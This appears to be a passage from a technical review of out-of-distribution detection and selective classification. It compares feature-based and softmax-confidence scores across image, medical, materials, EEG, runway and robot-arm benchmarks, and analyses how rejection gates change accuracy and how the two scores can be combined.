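Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier extended the FD-Shifts approach to about 20 scores, including several that Jaeger and colleagues had not tested. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. On each dataset, they trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer.

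They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups with the help of CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in a shared feature space. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the other CIFAR collection is near, house numbers are mid, and textures are far. Instead of naming a single winner, they used statistical tests to find the group of scores that they could not distinguish from the best. These scores were prominent in the leading groups:

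| Test data | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar data | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, several kinds of entropy |
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Mid and far | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

CTM measures the angle between the feature vector and the typical direction of a class. Kernel PCA error is a more flexible version of the residual.

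For both networks, scores computed from the softmax probabilities detect errors on familiar data better than the specialised detectors do, as in the earlier benchmarks. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one network design, although all four datasets contain small photographs.

The results under shift support distance-based scores less than they may appear to. Of the leaders that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier single out, NNGuide, fDBD and GradNorm use the output layer as well as the features, so only CTM and kernel PCA error are close to purely feature-based. Mahalanobis is not among the leaders. Their shifted data are also all new classes, and they too exclude errors on familiar data. The table therefore shows which scores recognise new classes but offers no evidence about unseen subclasses or corruptions.

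GradNorm, for example, was one of the most reliable scores for detecting new classes on the vision transformer, but it did badly at ranking errors on familiar data in the tests by Xia and Bouganis. A designer who chose it based on the lower rows of the table could end up with a poor detector of those errors.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the two networks to different degrees of *neural collapse*. In neural collapse, which can happen late in training, the feature vectors of each class contract around the class mean, and the class means line up with the weights of the output layer. Their convolutional network came close to this state on TinyImageNet. The feature vectors of familiar images then point in almost the same direction as their class mean, and those of images from new classes tend to fall between the class means, so a score based on angles works well.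 The fine-tuned transformer showed weaker collapse, perhaps because it kept some structure from pretraining, and angles to the class means were less useful.

The explanation fits the rankings, but the two networks differ both in design and in whether they were pretrained, so the experiment can't separate these influences. A pretrained convolutional network would be a useful third case.

### Medical benchmarks point both ways

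Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also summarise two medical benchmarks that seem to contradict each other. OpenMIBOOD (2025), by Gutbrod and colleagues, evaluated 24 detectors on 14 datasets and found that feature-based scores beat probability-based ones in most settings. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested failure detection on four kinds of medical image, with shifts such as added noise, a different data source or an unseen form of a disease. They found that no advanced score consistently beat MSP.

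OpenMIBOOD measured how well the detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images, while Bungert and colleagues measured how well the scores found wrong predictions. Anthony and Kamnitsas had found both results on skin and breast images, using the same networks and scores. OpenMIBOOD strongly supports using features to recognise unfamiliar scans, but it isn't evidence that they find misdiagnoses.

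### When the output is a number

Models that predict a quantity instead of a class have no softmax probabilities, so MSP isn't available. A feature-based score may be one of the few options that doesn't require changing the model.

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 such detectors on models that predict properties of materials, such as refractive index or stiffness. The models were graph neural networks, which represent a material as atoms with links between them. For each test, Yu and colleagues divided the materials by a chemical or structural rule, such as whether they are nitrides or have cubic crystals, then trained the model on the larger group and treated the smaller one as unfamiliar. Five properties, four network designs and 15 rules gave 264 usable combinations.

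The detectors could barely tell unfamiliar materials from familiar ones. The best one, which used the angle between a material's feature vector and its nearest training example, had an average AUROC-OOD of 53%. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups stayed at about 50%. The networks had apparently not kept the information that distinguishes the groups, just as the network trained on cats, trucks and aeroplanes had not learned what distinguishes a dog.

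But in 111 of the 264 combinations, the average error on unfamiliar materials was no larger than on familiar ones, so a detector that flagged the unfamiliar materials would have given a false warning about the predictions.

In the other 153, the more the model's error grew on the unfamiliar materials, the better the detectors recognised them. For the angle-based score, the growth in error accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC-OOD, and a doubling of the error was associated with a rise of about 18 points. For a Mahalanobis detector, it accounted for 21%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a shift that harms the predictions also moves the features away from the training data, where a detector can pick it up.

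This is the best support so far for the intuition that distance warns of error, but it concerns whole groups of materials. A detector could identify a badly predicted group without identifying the worst predictions within it. Yu and colleagues also ranked individual predictions and rejected those for the most unusual materials first. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and rejecting the largest errors first scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. They therefore found some of the large errors, even though they were close to guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as measured by AUROC-OOD.

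### Language models

These benchmarks cover images, video and materials, so they don't show how well feature-based scores rank the errors of language models. According to Müller and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2022) used one such score, the Mahalanobis distance, to filter the inputs of models that generate text. The results on images suggest that such a filter would work best when unusual requests are also the ones the model gets wrong, but this would need to be tested on a language model's own answers.

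## What happens when a detector filters predictions in a working system

AUROC-f describes how a score ranks predictions across every threshold, but a working gate uses only one. The people running the system care about how many of the accepted predictions are correct and how many correct predictions the gate rejects. How well the gate recognises unfamiliar inputs does not determine either number.

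### Accuracy after the gate

Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy before filtering, $k_c$ the share of correct predictions that the gate keeps, and $k_w$ the share of wrong ones that it keeps. The accuracy of the accepted predictions is then

$$a' = \frac{a\,k_c}{a\,k_c + (1-a)\,k_w}$$

The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{k_c}{k_w}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

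A gate that keeps a fraction $k_c$ of correct predictions and a fraction $k_w$ of wrong ones multiplies the odds that a prediction is correct by $k_c/k_w$. For example, a classifier that is 80% accurate has odds of 4 to 1. If the gate keeps 90% of its correct predictions and 45% of its wrong ones, the odds double to 8 to 1, so 89% of the predictions it keeps are correct.

The gate raises accuracy only if it keeps a larger share of the correct predictions ($k_c$) than of the wrong ones ($k_w$). If the two shares are equal, accuracy stays the same however many predictions the gate rejects, and if $k_c$ is smaller, accuracy falls.

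### A thousand inputs

Suppose a system receives 800 familiar inputs, on which the classifier is 80% accurate, and 200 covariate-shifted inputs, on which it is 60% accurate. A feature-based detector keeps the predictions for 75% of the familiar inputs and 20% of the shifted ones. Within each group, it is equally likely to keep a correct prediction and an incorrect one.

| | Familiar | Shifted | All |
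|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct predictions | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| Accepted predictions | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Correct and accepted | 480 | 24 | 504 |

The gate withholds 360 predictions, of which 256 are correct and 104 are wrong. This raises accuracy from 76% to 78.8% (504 of the remaining 640).

The gate raises overall accuracy only by changing the mix of inputs. Familiar inputs make up 80% of what arrives and 94% of what the gate accepts, while accuracy within each group stays the same. If the classifier had been 76% accurate on both groups, the gate would have kept 64% of the correct predictions and 64% of the wrong ones, leaving accuracy unchanged. If it had been 90% accurate on the shifted inputs, the gate would have lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 80.6%.

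The gain also depends on the share of inputs that are shifted. In the next table, only this share changes, while the classifier and gate stay the same.

| Share of inputs that are shifted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct predictions lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 79.0% | 79.7% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 76.0% | 78.8% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 70.0% | 75.8% | 1.8 |
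| 80% | 64.0% | 69.7% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 1.5 |

The gate provides no gain when the inputs are all familiar or all shifted, because there is no mixture to change. The gain peaks at about 6.4 points, when two-thirds of the inputs are shifted. It would be 5.8 points on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and shifted inputs, but 0.7 points in a clinic where 5% of the images are shifted.

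Operators rarely know what share of inputs is shifted. They can see how often the gate rejects an input, but to calculate the share from that rate they must also know how often the gate rejects shifted inputs, which varies a great deal from one kind of shift to another. In this example, an operator who saw a rejection rate of 36% would need to know that the gate rejects 80% of shifted inputs to infer that 20% of inputs are shifted.

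### Gates on runway images

Filtering can improve or worsen measured results, as an experiment on aircraft landing shows. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to find the runway in a picture taken during the approach. The network was tested on 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen in training. A prediction counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or marked something else as a runway.

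One of their gates uses only the image. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects any image with a value that is extreme compared with the training images. This gate doesn't use the network at all, so it is a real example of a gate that operates without regard to whether the prediction is correct.

Another gate does use the network, and Dario and colleagues class it as feature-based. It records the ranges of values that correct detections produced in the last layer before the output, and rejects an image if a detection's values fall outside those ranges.

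The accuracies in this table follow from the reported rates at which each gate rejected correct and wrong predictions. "Accepted" is the share of all images that the gate accepted.

| Test images | Gate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Image properties | 79.8% | 80.1% | 81% |
| Ordinary | Network values | 79.8% | 81.9% | 89% |
| Heavy fog | Image properties | 70.7% | 77% | 5% |
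| Heavy fog | Network values | 70.7% | 74.3% | 83% |
| Medium frosted blur | Image properties | 61.4% | 59.5% | 81% |
| Medium frosted blur | Network values | 61.4% | 60.8% | 83% |
| Medium noise | Image properties | 40.0% | none accepted | 0% |
| Medium noise | Network values | 40.0% | 31.1% | 82% |

On ordinary images, the image-property gate kept about 81% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones, so it rejected about a fifth of the images for almost no gain. The gate on network values did better while rejecting fewer images. This is modest evidence that the network's internal values contain information about errors that is missing from the image properties.

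Under medium noise, however, the gate on network values kept 94% of the wrong predictions and only 64% of the correct ones, which made accuracy much worse. This is probably because the gate examines the detections the network makes. If noise stops the network from finding any runway, the gate has nothing to examine and presumably lets the image through as normal.

A third gate checks whether the aircraft's position and angle fit the approach that the system was designed for. Using all three gates together raised accuracy on ordinary images to 82.3%. They removed about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct predictions. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors currently reject too many good predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

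### A brain-recording classifier with two gates

The clearest demonstration that filtering out unfamiliar inputs can be worthwhile comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to label two-second EEG segments as normal or abnormal, using a hospital dataset with more than 2,300 patients.

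The unfamiliar data consisted of a shifted copy of every test segment, resampled at 200 measurements per second. The classifier was meant to receive signals at 100, so these looked stretched and unusually smooth. Bomatter and Gouk say such mismatches are common in practice.

The detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a separate generative model that learns from unlabelled recordings to turn random noise into realistic EEG. Running the model backwards turns a recording into noise, which should look Gaussian if the recording resembles the training data. SITN measures how far this noise departs from Gaussian, and its threshold is set to reject about 1% of familiar segments.

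The other gate converted MSP into an estimated probability that the prediction was correct, using familiar validation data, and rejected predictions with an estimate below 60%. In the combined system, a prediction had to pass both gates.

| Gate | Familiar only: coverage | Familiar only: accuracy | With shifted copies: coverage | With shifted copies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
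| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Half of the mixed test set was shifted, so the classifier must have been right on about 54.5% of the shifted segments, compared with 50% for guessing. SITN removed nearly all of the shifted segments, which restored the classifier's accuracy to its level on familiar data. It kept 59% of the correct predictions and 29% of the wrong ones.

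MSP kept 92% of the correct predictions and 84% of the wrong ones. Its coverage rose when the shifted copies were added because it accepted about 90% of them, slightly more than of the familiar segments. The classifier was often more confident on the shifted copies than on the originals, and MSP had an AUROC-OOD of only 38%.

When skin and breast images were filtered, a stricter MSP gate alone might have done as well as two gates. That is unlikely here, because a stricter MSP threshold would probably have kept at least as many shifted segments as familiar ones. The two gates reached 84.1% accuracy. If half of the segments accepted by MSP alone were shifted, and the classifier was right on 60% of those, overall accuracy could be at most 80%, even with no errors on familiar segments.

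Half is a very large share of inputs to be shifted, though. By a rough calculation from the table, if 10% of the segments were shifted, accuracy without a gate would be about 78%. SITN and MSP would each raise it to about 81% and accept about 88% or 89% of the segments. With fewer shifted segments, MSP alone would give the higher accuracy, although it would also reject more predictions. SITN protects better against a recording fault that affects every segment, while MSP improves accuracy more in a clinic whose equipment nearly always works.

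On familiar segments alone, MSP predicted accuracy well except at its very highest values, where accuracy dropped. SITN was of little use for predicting accuracy on these segments, although accuracy did drop among the 1% that SITN scored as most unusual.

**The result for feature-based scores.** SITN has no access to the classifier or its features, so its success is not evidence that a feature-based gate would work. In an appendix, Bomatter and Gouk tested the Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's last hidden layer. These are its AUROC-OOD values on the hospital collection, with the range covering different strengths or versions of each change:

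| Change to the recording | Mahalanobis | SITN |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 55–65% | 95–99% |
| Shuffled channels | 58–78% | 75–94% |
| Different reference electrode | 79–85% | nearly 100% |
| Low frequencies removed | 29–35% | 60–87% |
| High frequencies removed | 50–54% | 82–99% |

The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC-OOD of 65% for the resampling used in the filtering experiment. If its scores for familiar and shifted segments followed bell curves of equal width, a gate that rejected 1% of the familiar segments would reject only about 4% of the shifted ones, and accuracy would stay near 68%.

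Removing low frequencies made the Mahalanobis detector score recordings as more in-distribution than the originals, and the effect grew as more frequencies were removed. Perhaps a weaker signal produces smaller feature values, which lie closer to the class means. A system that screened recordings with this score would accept the altered ones more readily than the originals.

In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk tested differences between people, which are subtler than deliberate changes to recordings. They trained a classifier on one person's recordings to tell whether that person was imagining moving their left or right hand, then tested it on eight other people. SITN clearly separated all eight from the person in the training data, and accuracy fell considerably for six of them. The classifier was more accurate on the other two than on the original person, so a strict SITN filter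 would have withheld the most accurate predictions in the experiment.

MSP was highest for those two people, but it was also high for someone on whom the classifier did worse than chance. This is only an illustration because it covers nine people, but it shows why correctly detecting that a person is unfamiliar isn't enough to decide whether to use the prediction.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it removes

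A monitor is a component that checks a model's predictions while the system is running. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. They call the set of inputs that a model gets right its *scope*, and they use the term *out-of-model-scope detection* for the task of rejecting all other inputs.

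Their argument begins with the purpose of a monitor, which is to stop errors before they cause harm. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a substitute for detecting errors, based on the belief that a network predicts correctly on inputs like its training data and incorrectly on all others. Researchers often need a substitute when they can't measure what they care about, but they don't need one here because a labelled test set lets them check which predictions are wrong.

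Guérin and colleagues, like Jaeger and colleagues, object that the boundary of the familiar data is unclear under covariate shift. For example, when they brightened CIFAR-10 images by increasing factors, a classifier's accuracy fell gradually, from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs to see what better detectors could achieve. The simulation used the true labels for familiar and unfamiliar data. They combined three familiar datasets with new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to fool a network). With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases.

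They measured recall, the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects ($1-k_w$), and precision, the share of rejected predictions that are wrong. A flawless out-of-distribution detector had a median recall below 93% even with new classes, the case that suits it best. In at least half of those cases, more than 7% of the classifier's errors were on familiar images, so the detector missed them. Precision was 100%, since every prediction on a new class is wrong.

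With covariate shifts and attacks, both measures were lower. For example, if a system receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened enough to reduce accuracy to 55.2%, the classifier makes 63 errors on the originals and 448 on the brightened images. The perfect detector rejects all the brightened images, so it catches 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, but also discards 552 correct predictions, over half of what it rejects. Accuracy rises from 74% on all the images to 94% on those it accepts.

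Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them. The other four used MSP or energy, with and without capping large features. In pairwise comparisons across all 54 cases, the monitors ranked differently at finding unfamiliar inputs than at finding errors. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but didn't stand out in the usual test of finding unfamiliar inputs.

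*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) makes a similar case about which familiar images a gate should accept. It compared MSP with GradNorm on ImageNet by the share of unfamiliar images each wrongly accepted. MSP did 27.5% worse than GradNorm when the threshold had to keep 95% of all familiar images, but 16.6% better when it had to keep 95% of the correctly classified ones. GradNorm's advantage therefore came from the misclassified familiar images, as the energy score's did in the tests by Xia and Bouganis.

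Training a monitor on misclassified images as if they were normal examples makes little sense. Guérin and colleagues point out that their CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that such images tend to be outliers, which stretch the boxes used by the Outside-the-Box monitor. Removing them raised the monitor's average recall from 75% to 77%, barely changed its precision, and took almost no extra work.

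A feature-based monitor can beat confidence scores even when both are judged by how well they catch errors. Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom are in Guérin's group, also ran SENA and four other monitors on 16 sets of distorted images, such as blurred or rotated ones. They scored each monitor by the correlation between its rejections and the classifier's errors. Outside-the-Box, which uses features, beat MSP on 14 of the 16 sets and had the best average rank, 1.6 out of five, compared with 3.8 for MSP. SENA's average rank was 2.5, about the same as energy and the largest logit.

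The thresholds explain at least part of this. Ferreira and colleagues allowed no tuning on test data, which is realistic, and set the MSP threshold using the training images. A classifier makes few errors on its training images, so the best threshold there may be far too lenient for distorted ones. The researchers also chose distortions strong enough to cause many errors, so a filter that rejects nearly all distorted images will catch many of those errors. Both feature-based monitors also rejected many correct predictions. The result therefore supports Outside-the-Box as a conservative filter when an operator has no shifted data for setting a threshold, but it doesn't show that features rank errors better.

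*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on photographs of new classes and on corrupted photographs of known classes. Every detector gave correctly classified corrupted photographs scores similar to those of new classes. A threshold that rejected 75% of the new-class images therefore also discarded many correct predictions, and far more of them on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones.

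### When the gate decides what gets checked

A gate can also control whether another safety check runs. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) built such a system for a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before the robot moves, a gate classifies the scene and instruction as familiar or unfamiliar. If they are unfamiliar, a failure predictor uses the robot's movements and the model's internal features to keep updating the estimated risk that the task will fail. If they are familiar, the system gives no risk estimate.

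The gate is a classifier that uses the average features of the image and the text. It was trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it reached an AUROC-OOD of 94.5% on tasks left out of its training. A nearest-neighbour distance score that used only familiar examples reached 81.8%.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 1,400 attempts with seven kinds of shift, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. The robot succeeded in 751 of them, so knowing only that an input was unfamiliar did little to predict the outcome.

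| Gate's decision on the shifted attempts | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, so the failure predictor runs | 1,184 | 580 | 604 |
| Familiar, so there is no risk score | 216 | 171 | 45 |

The gate therefore left 45 eventual failures, 7% of the total, without a risk score. In those cases, the failure predictor would not have warned an operator, however badly the robot was moving.

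The attempts the gate missed failed much less often than those it caught (21% against 51%). Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of shift. The failure rate was highest when the camera was moved (77.5%), and the gate caught all of those attempts. It was lowest when the objects were rearranged (27.5%), and the gate missed 39% of those. The shifts that were easiest to detect were therefore often the most harmful, but stopping the robot at every alarm would have prevented 580 successes.

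The gate also barely helped the failure predictor. After 60 actions, the predictor separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 85.3% on the attempts the gate passed to it, and 85.0% on all 1,400. Each risk estimate took less than a millisecond once the features were available. It seems better to run the predictor on every attempt and use the gate's verdict as one of its inputs. But Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on shifted attempts, so someone would first have to check that it works on familiar ones.

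### Is a correct answer on an unfamiliar input worth keeping?

All these counts include rejected correct predictions as losses, which defenders of OOD gates dispute. Anthony and colleagues argue that a prediction on an unfamiliar input may be right by coincidence, which doesn't make it trustworthy. Dario and colleagues describe rejecting unfamiliar images as a precaution and consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare conditions.

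How much luck is involved depends on the task. As a simple model, suppose that a classifier either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $C$ classes. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{1-a}{a\,(C-1)}$$

For the resampled EEG segments, with two classes and 54.5% accuracy, this puts the share of correct predictions that were lucky guesses at 83%. Most of the correct predictions that SITN rejected were therefore probably guesses, and the gate lost very little by rejecting them. For the mildly brightened CIFAR-10 images, with ten classes and 80.4% accuracy, the share is less than 3%, so a gate that rejected those correct predictions would mostly lose ones based on what the classifier had learned.

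The formula leaves out answers that are right for a bad reason, such as a diagnosis that depends on a ruler in the photograph. These answers can be as fragile as guesses, so the defence is stronger in medicine than the formula suggests.

Even a prediction based on luck can be worth using if errors do little harm. If withholding an answer does no harm in itself, it is better to withhold a group of predictions when one error does more harm than $a/(1-a)$ correct answers do good, where $a$ is the group's accuracy. This limit is 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 4 at 80%. In the thousand-input example, a designer who thinks an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good should therefore withhold the predictions on shifted inputs and use those on familiar ones. If an error does ten times as much harm, the classifier isn't accurate enough for the familiar inputs either, and adding an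 OOD gate will not fix that.

This calculation requires the accuracy on the shifted inputs, which an operator usually doesn't know. Accuracy on familiar inputs is easy to estimate from held-out test data, but there is no such data for an unexpected shift. On the skin photographs studied by Anthony and colleagues, black ink reduced accuracy less than half as much as purple ink did, and there was no obvious way to predict that difference. Rejecting an unfamiliar input is prudent mainly because the classifier's accuracy on it is unknown. Once an operator has labelled examples of a shift and finds that the classifier is still accurate on them, there is much less reason to reject such inputs.

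The rarity of unusual conditions is a weaker defence of the gate than it seems. When few inputs are shifted, the gate rejects few correct predictions on them, but it also prevents few errors, and it still rejects familiar inputs by mistake. Of the 256 correct predictions lost in the thousand-input example, 160 were on familiar inputs, where the losses can't be excused by calling the predictions lucky or the rejections cautious. A gate that rejected 1% of familiar inputs, as Bomatter and Gouk intended for SITN, would lose only about 6 correct predictions on familiar inputs, but its detector would have to be good enough to catch the shifted inputs at that strict limit.

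## Ways of combining a feature score with a confidence score

A system may need to reject wrong predictions on familiar inputs as well as inputs from new classes. Confidence scores are better at detecting the wrong predictions, and feature-based scores can sometimes detect inputs from new classes that the classifier labels with confidence. It therefore makes sense to use both, but it is difficult to decide how much each should count.

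### The optimal rejection rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule for a system that pays for accepted errors on familiar inputs, for accepted unfamiliar inputs and for rejected familiar inputs. It should reject an input $x$ if

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\Big)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

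Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one. The cost of accepting an error on a familiar input is $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$, so the three costs add to 1. $P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)$ is the true probability of label $y$ for a familiar input $x$, so the large bracket is the probability that even the most likely label is wrong. $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at $x$. The ratio $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is high where unfamiliar inputs are much more concentrated than familiar ones.

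The rule comes from comparing the loss from accepting $x$ with the loss from rejecting it. The loss from accepting is $(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})$ times the density of misclassified in-distribution inputs at $x$, plus $c_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}(x)$. The loss from rejecting is $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the inequality.

The rule amounts to an MSP threshold that rises as the input looks less familiar. For example, if $c_{\text{in}}$ is 0.1, $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0.3, and MSP equals the true probability of being right, the system accepts an input with a density ratio of zero when its MSP is at least 83%. The threshold rises to 93% at a ratio of 0.2, and above a ratio of one third the system rejects the input whatever its MSP.

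If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, only the probability of error matters, and a fixed MSP threshold is the right rule. If $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ add up to 1, accepted errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty and only the density ratio matters, which is pure OOD detection. In between, neither score is enough on its own. MSP, for example, is 50% for an image that looks equally like an ape and a bear, whether the chance that it shows some third animal is 1% or 90%.

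Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, reached the same kind of rule from three different goals. One minimises total cost, as above. Another minimises the error rate on accepted familiar inputs, subject to accepting at least a given share of familiar inputs and at most a given share of unfamiliar ones. The remaining one replaces the limit on accepted unfamiliar inputs with a minimum share of familiar inputs among those accepted. In each case the best score is

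$$s(x)=r(x)+\mu\,g(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the probability of error on a familiar input, $g(x)$ is the density ratio, and the system rejects inputs with high values. Only the weight $\mu$ and the threshold depend on the goal. When the goal is to minimise cost, $\mu$ is proportional to the odds that an input is unfamiliar. Those odds are 1 to 19 if 5% of inputs are unfamiliar and 1 to 1 if half are, so the density ratio deserves 19 times as much weight in the second setting. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images can therefore suggest a weight that is far too high for a clinic.

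Both papers assume that every prediction on an unfamiliar input is wrong, which is true when the input belongs to a new class. Under covariate shift, the best rule can be very different. If an image has the same probability of each label whichever distribution it comes from, and rejecting a shifted image carries the same penalty as rejecting a familiar one, the density ratio no longer matters and the best rule depends only on the probability of error. A feature score can then help only by indicating that the classifier may have estimated this probability badly.

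### The missing half of the rule

Softmax training gives a reasonable estimate of the probability of error on familiar inputs. The density ratio is much harder to estimate because $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of inputs the designer has not seen. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no method can be guaranteed to learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions.

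A feature-based score relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, describes only where familiar inputs are dense. It gives the density ratio between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only if the unfamiliar ones are spread evenly over the feature space, which real ones probably aren't.

Even under that assumption, if familiar features are Gaussian, the best rule is close to an MSP threshold with a separate cut-off for extreme distances, rather than a sum that includes the distance itself. The ratio grows roughly as $e^{d/2}$, where $d$ is the squared distance to the nearest class, so it goes from negligible to overwhelming over a narrow range of distances. In the earlier example with 512 features, $d$ has a standard deviation of 32 on familiar inputs, and a rise of 14, less than half a standard deviation, multiplies the ratio by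 about a thousand.

### Two gates

The filter for skin and breast images and the combined EEG system both worked this way, with a separate threshold for each score.

A two-gate detector rejects any input that fails the feature gate, however high its confidence, and uses only confidence to decide which of the remaining predictions to accept. Small differences in feature distance between ordinary inputs therefore have no effect. The disadvantage is that each gate rejects some correct predictions, so the designer has to decide how to divide the acceptable number of these rejections between the gates.

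### Sums and products

A single combined score needs only one threshold. ViM adds a feature score and a confidence score, while GradNorm multiplies them. In tests by Xia and Bouganis, both were much worse than MSP at separating errors on in-distribution inputs from correct predictions.

Their explanation is easiest to see on a graph with the confidence score on the horizontal axis and the feature score on the vertical axis. On familiar data, correct and wrong predictions differ in confidence but hardly at all in feature score. A threshold on the sum of the two scores is a sloping line, so it accepts some doubtful predictions because their features look especially normal, and rejects some confident ones because their features look slightly unusual. A steeper line reduces this problem but is worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

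Another weakness of a product is that its ranking depends on where the feature score's zero happens to be. Suppose one input has a confidence score of 0.9 and a feature score of 2, and another has 0.6 and 3. Both products are 1.8. Adding 10 to every feature score doesn't change their order, but the products become 10.8 and 7.8.

Sums that add a raw distance or residual do badly, even though the optimal rule is also a sum, because the optimal rule adds a density ratio instead. If the two distributions are well separated, this ratio is close to zero for nearly all familiar inputs, so adding it does not change their ranking. A raw distance or residual varies considerably among familiar inputs, and most of that variation is unrelated to error.

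### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) to use a feature score without disturbing the ranking of familiar errors:

$$C(S_1,S_2)=-(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\big(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\big)$$

$S_1$ is the confidence score, such as MSP, and $S_1^{\max}$ is its largest possible value, which is 1 for MSP. $S_2$ is the feature score, signed so that lower values mean less familiar inputs. Xia and Bouganis used either the size of the feature vector or the negated residual as $S_2$.

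The first bracket measures the classifier's doubt, and the second multiplies that doubt by a factor that depends on the features. The constants come from the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $S_2$ on familiar data:

$$a=m-3\sigma \qquad b=1/\sigma$$

No unfamiliar examples are necessary. The table shows what happens to a prediction with an MSP of 95%, and so a doubt of 5%.

| Feature score | Factor | Doubt after multiplication |
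|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| 1 standard deviation below average | 1.14 | 5.7% |
| 3 below | 2 | 10% |
| 5 below | 8.4 | 42% |

When the features look normal, the exponential term is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1 and SIRC ranks inputs almost exactly as MSP does. The factor becomes large only when the feature score is well below its usual range.

SIRC barely lowers the score of an unfamiliar input that the classifier labels with near certainty, because multiplying a tiny doubt by 8 still leaves it small. If MSP is exactly 100%, the input gets the highest possible score whatever its features are. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule does not have this multiplicative form, so SIRC may be suboptimal in general.

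### The designs on one example

The 512-feature example shows how much the choice of design can matter. Suppose the inputs shifted by 10 units along a noise feature now belong to a new class, so every prediction on them is wrong. Each method in the table has a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs. The sum adds the log-odds of the predicted class to the negated squared distance, after dividing each by its standard deviation. The log-odds rank inputs exactly as MSP does. In the two-gate system, MSP rejects 4% of familiar inputs and distance rejects 1%.

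| Method | Familiar errors rejected | New-class inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66% | 5% |
| Squared distance | 6% | 89% |
| Sum | 30% | 70% |
| SIRC | 66% | 9% |
| Two gates | 59% | 73% |

The two gates beat the sum on both measures. SIRC keeps all of MSP's ability to detect errors on familiar inputs but rejects few new-class inputs. A typical shifted input is about three standard deviations further away than a familiar one. SIRC therefore doubles the uncertainty score (1 − MSP), but that may only raise it from 0.03% to 0.06%.

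This is an unusually hard case for SIRC because the shift doesn't affect confidence. Unfamiliar photographs usually lower the classifier's confidence somewhat, and SIRC can amplify that drop.

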